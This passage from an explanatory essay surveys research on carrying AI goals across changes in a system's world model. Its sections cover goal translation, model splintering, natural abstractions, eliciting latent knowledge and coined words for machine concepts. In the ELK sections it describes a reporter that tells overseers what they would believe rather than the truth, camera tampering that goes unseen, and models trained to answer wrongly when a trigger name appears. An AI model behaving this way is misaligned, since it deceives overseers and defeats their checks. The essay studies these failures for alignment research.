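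He also proposes a model with several levels, which would use wings for aerodynamics, atoms for chemistry and nuclei for nuclear engineering. The levels would coexist, and the goal could still be defined in terms of atoms. He knew of no mathematical account of how such a model would work.

A commenter on the page objects that the difficulty comes from the toy example. The commenter argues that nobody would write such a goal into a real system by hand, and that whatever process taught the system what "programmer" means should also carry that meaning over to new physics. I find this convincing as an objection to fixed entries, but it doesn't settle how a learned concept will apply to cases like carbon-14, which its training examples never covered.

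### Carrying a goal from one model to another

De Blanc proposed a way to do the translation automatically. It works for models with a finite number of hidden states. Each action moves the agent from one state to another with certain probabilities, and each state produces certain observations. For action x, let T₀ˣ be the table of movements in the old model and T₁ˣ the table in the new one, and let A₀ and A₁ be the tables of observations. He looks for a map φ from new states to old ones and a map ψ in the other direction that satisfy, as nearly as possible,

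T₁ˣ ≈ ψT₀ˣφ and A₁ ≈ A₀φ,

together with the same two conditions with the models exchanged. The first condition means that we can predict the result of an action in the new model by translating the state into the old model, acting there and translating back. The maps may give probabilities instead of a single answer. de Blanc measures the remaining mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence and has a computer adjust both maps to reduce it. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it maps to.

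His example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best of ten runs gave this map:

| New cell | Old cell |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
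| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The goal carries over exactly, since only the new right end gets any value. A goal of standing in old cell 2 would be harder to carry over. New cell 2 would get a value of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. These values are reasonable if the goal meant "somewhere left of centre" but wrong if it meant "next to the left end", and neither model shows which was intended. If the agent is equally likely to be in any of the five cells, knowing its new position leaves about 0.2 bits of uncertainty about its old one.

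De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt. It requires both models to have the same sensors and actions, it takes too much computation for large models, and his program often returned a map that wasn't the best. He leaves continuous models and time steps of different lengths to others.

Another limit is that the method matches states only by what the agent can observe and how the states respond to its actions. If the new model distinguishes a diamond from a fake that looks the same and responds the same way to everything the agent can do, the method will map both to "diamond". The old model had no separate state for the fake, so the method has no basis for giving the fake a lower value.

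### Model splintering

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, studied what happens when the features that define a concept stop occurring together. He calls this *model splintering* and thinks a large share of AI safety problems are examples of it.

In Armstrong's account, a model consists of some features, a range of environments in which it is valid, and probabilities that connect the features. A better model covers those environments and perhaps others, and a map q takes each familiar environment e in the new model to its description in the old one. If R is a reward defined on the old features, a new reward R* agrees with it when

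R*(e) = R(q(e))

for every familiar environment. Usually many different rewards pass this test.

He borrows an example from Yudkowsky about a factory that sorts two kinds of object. *Rubes* are smooth red cubes, and *bleggs* are furry blue eggs that glow in the dark. A system rewarded for each rube could count red objects, smooth objects, cubes or objects that don't glow, or use any weighted average of the four, and get the same total in the factory. The reward splinters when someone brings in a furry red cube that doesn't glow, which is worth 1 to a system that counts red objects, 0 to one that counts smooth objects, and 0.75 to one that gives the four features equal weight.

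The same thing could happen with carbon. A carbon-14 atom behaves chemically like other carbon but weighs almost exactly as much as an ordinary nitrogen atom. Before chemists discovered isotopes, defining carbon by weight and defining it by chemical behaviour would have seemed interchangeable.

Because of splintering, a conditional entropy of zero in familiar conditions isn't enough. The new model may determine the old label in every case people have labelled, yet the furry red cube may have no old label to recover. Armstrong suggests that a system should check whether the plausible versions of its reward disagree, and act cautiously or ask people when they do. To exclude contrived rules, such as one that counts every red object except a particular one, he requires the plausible versions to be simple, but he doesn't settle how to measure simplicity.

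A commenter pointed out that a concept can also fail when the model hasn't changed. If every cat in a classifier's training pictures is black and every dog is white, the classifier may learn to sort by colour and then label a white cat a dog. It has only one version of the concept, so a check for disagreement between versions would find nothing wrong. The commenter also warned against expecting such checks to catch every bad situation.

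### Wentworth's disagreement with Yudkowsky

The diamond example assumes that the machine's model contains something that corresponds to carbon. In *AGI Ruin*-style arguments from 2022, Yudkowsky had described AI systems as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (Wentworth, 2024) traces most of the difference between Wentworth's and Yudkowsky's expectations to disagreement over this kind of assumption. Wentworth's best guess was that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, and he gave Yudkowsky's side about a 10 to 20 per cent chance of being right.

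Wentworth argued that nearly every technical plan for controlling a system would fail if human concepts had no faithful translation into its internal terms. The system couldn't reliably follow instructions, because their meaning would be lost. A goal of keeping humans alive would apply to its own version of "human", which might include things we wouldn't recognise as people. Alternatively, a translation might exist but be extremely long, and training would then have to be very precise to instil it.

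Yudkowsky replied that he expected agreement to vary with the kind of concept. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in such a system, because electrons are part of the environment. He expected less agreement on concepts to do with actions, and least on *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, a system that doesn't experience effort may have no category for "easy to understand". He regards human values as heavily reflective. He also guessed that more of his disagreement with Wentworth was about whether machine learning can reliably give a system an intended goal, even when a short translation exists. Wentworth doubted that they disagreed on this, because he doesn't expect ordinary training to do so either.

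Another commenter answered that facts about human minds are part of the environment too. People's behaviour depends on what they value, so a system that predicts people well should represent their values in some form. Knowing the right answers to a mathematics test helps someone predict students' mistakes. The commenter added that this gives no reason to expect the system to share those values.

### A predictor that uses only quantum fields

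Wentworth described a system that models the whole world directly as quantum fields, to show how a capable system might work without human concepts. Its simulation includes people, so their concepts are present in some sense, but its reasoning doesn't use them. To give it an instruction about a company, we would have to specify the company in terms of fields.

A reader objected that such a system could still talk to us, and could surely work out what people mean by "company", just as a physicist who knows relativity can answer a school question about falling balls in Newton's terms. Wentworth, who was arguing for a position he thinks unlikely, replied that the system wouldn't need to work out what people mean. It could simulate the consequences of each sound its loudspeaker might make and choose the sound with the best result. In an exam, it could predict which answers the examiner would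 mark correct without considering what the questions mean.

The reader then suggested asking the system to improve a company "in a way that we would accept", with the words understood as people understand them. The system can predict whether a person would call something a company, so it could check its plan against that prediction. Wentworth answered that predicting our judgements doesn't give the system a goal stated in our terms. The goal is still stated in the system's own terms, which may match ours in training and differ elsewhere.

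Someone else in the discussion said the difference would show when nobody is there to approve or reject each action. While a person is there, the system only has to predict that person's response, but otherwise "would a human accept this?" refers to whatever stand-in for a human the system learned in training. A sceptic replied that a system trained on books would have had constant practice at inferring people's opinions from its simulations, and that a person could always be present. The sceptic's first point has some force, but practice at predicting what an author wrote doesn't ensure that the system's goal refers to those predictions.

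Another reader argued that a system with wholly foreign concepts couldn't understand human science either. It would have to repeat centuries of experiments, which would take a long time no matter how fast it could think. If it understood our books well enough to skip that work, it could probably understand our values too.

No real system could work like the quantum predictor, because a full description of 300 particles with two states each takes about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The example proves that good prediction doesn't require human concepts. But any real predictor has to summarise, so it gives little reason to think that a system with limited memory wouldn't use human concepts.

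### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even if a system has the knowledge we want, we would still need a way to extract it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a network that predicts what cameras will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras. The network may contain the information that this has happened, but the footage won't show it.

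In the standard example, the cameras watch a diamond in a vault. We train a second network, the *reporter*, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" For training, people supply the answers in situations simple enough for them to judge. Two very different reporters would do perfectly:

- The *direct translator* finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
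- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and says that.

If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the direct translator answers "no" when asked whether the diamond is still there, and the human simulator answers "yes". The two give the same answer on every example that people can label correctly from the footage.

*Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the problem using *Bayes nets*, diagrams of variables and the probabilities that connect them. The predictor and the human each have their own net. The direct translator maps the predictor's hidden variables onto the human's. The human simulator translates only the observations, then infers the rest using the human's net.

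The Alignment Research Center, which published the original report, offered prizes for training methods that would favour the direct translator. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since the human simulator always gives the same answer to the same footage. *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could defeat this. If a person who saw the footage would be 95 per cent sure that the diamond is there, the reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers and answer "no" 5 per cent of the time. The variation in its answers would have nothing to do with where the diamond is.

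If the predictor has only refined human concepts, a translation from its concepts to ours can be as short as "six protons means carbon". If its concepts cut across ours, the translation gets longer, but a simulation of human judgement need not. Training that favours simple reporters would then be most likely to produce one that simulates human judgement when we most needed one that translates what the predictor knows.

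Gerlach's *Eliciting latent knowledge* gives the abstract of a talk in which Christiano said that finding out what a model knows in only the most "straightforward" cases would still go much of the way towards safe use of powerful AI. In these cases, such as whether a diamond is in a vault, people can be fairly sure what the model knows and can easily put it into words.

### Where this work stands

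Experiments have concentrated on cases where researchers know the truth. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes training language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Researchers can test whether a probe of the model's activity matches the correct answer or the one the model gives. This is a good test of whether a model's knowledge can be read when its output is wrong. But people know how to answer the questions, so the test can't show whether probing would work for concepts that people lack.

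*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reviews signs that language models often contain knowledge before they express it reliably. For example, they can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and they get better at this with scale. The paper's method is to train a model under several labelled levels of oversight and then ask it for the behaviour that would suit an ideal evaluator. The result depends on whether the model extends the pattern towards the truth or only towards what a more careful person would believe.

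In *MechELK*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) propose a framework based on *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) report a negative result, judging by the title of their paper, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. An impossibility proof applies only under its own assumptions, so it needn't rule out success in straightforward cases. Five years after the original report, researchers disagree about whether the general problem has a solution.

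### New words for machine concepts

All these proposals try to express a system's knowledge in words people already have. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that we should also coin new ones. If researchers find a unit that responds to cheerful reviews and call it the "sentiment" unit, they will tend to assume it matches the human concept. A new word would remind them that it may not.

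One method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and training adjusts only the new word's list, using pairs of better and worse responses. Because nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before when the new word is absent.

The method can teach a human concept to a model. In one test, Google's model Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had about a 20 per cent chance of having guessed correctly. Random guessing has a 69 per cent chance after 10 guesses. With a new word that meant roughly "varied", Gemma's guesses became much more diverse.

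Hewitt and colleagues also tried the other direction, training a new word on the responses that Gemma rated highest and lowest. When they asked for "extremely good" answers, with the new word in place of "good", Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" answers. The word had captured something about how Gemma rates responses, but the difference is modest.

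In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can explain such a word. They trained words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and short answers. They then asked Gemma to describe each word and put the description into the prompt in place of the word. On average, the new words moved Gemma's behaviour 92 per cent of the way from its usual responses to the training examples, and the descriptions moved it 83 per cent.

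Single-word synonyms did worse. Gemma produced an odd one, "lack", for a word that meant "in one sentence". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini, a larger Google model, also shortened its answers, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such a word a *machine-only synonym*. A description can therefore work on a model and still mislead the person who reads it.

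Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as systems surpass people, because people don't yet know how to do what those systems will do. This doesn't follow, since a system can surpass people without using unfamiliar concepts. A calculator multiplies faster than anyone using the ordinary concept of multiplication, and the AlphaZero puzzle with the queen sacrifice seemed to combine ideas that chess players already had. Their practical point is stronger. People can't easily reason with a concept that takes a page to state, even if the page uses only ordinary words.

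### What each approach would need

The requirements depend on what has happened to the human concept.

| Approach | Refinement | Coexistence | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a goal | a map from new states to old, and decisions about new distinctions | a way to keep the goal attached to the human concept while the system plans with others | new decisions by people about what they want |
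| Checking for splintering | examples in which the old features come apart | a test of which concept controls behaviour | a warning before the system acts in unfamiliar conditions |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | training that favours the direct translator | access to the concepts used in planning as well as in conversation | questions about outcomes that people can still describe |
| Coining new words | names for the new subdivisions | separate names for the human and machine versions | examples from which people can learn the concept |

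If a more capable system refines human concepts, most of the technical work is finding the map between those concepts and its own. People then have to settle cases like carbon-14, and the system can help by listing the distinctions their old concept ignored.

The coexistence of human concepts with other concepts is easier to mistake for success. A language model needs human concepts to talk to people, so a probe will probably find them. But the model may plan with other concepts, like the planetarium software that labels Ptolemy's planets. To find out, researchers would have to change a human concept inside the model and see whether its plans change as well as its answers.

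If the system has replaced a concept, people can still ask about things they could check. They might not understand how it represents the contents of the vault, but they could ask whether the stone would scratch glass, or turn into carbon dioxide if burned. The answers would help people judge a plan the system had already made. They would be less reliable as a goal, because a system that searched for anything that passed those tests might find a substitute that fails a test nobody thought to include.
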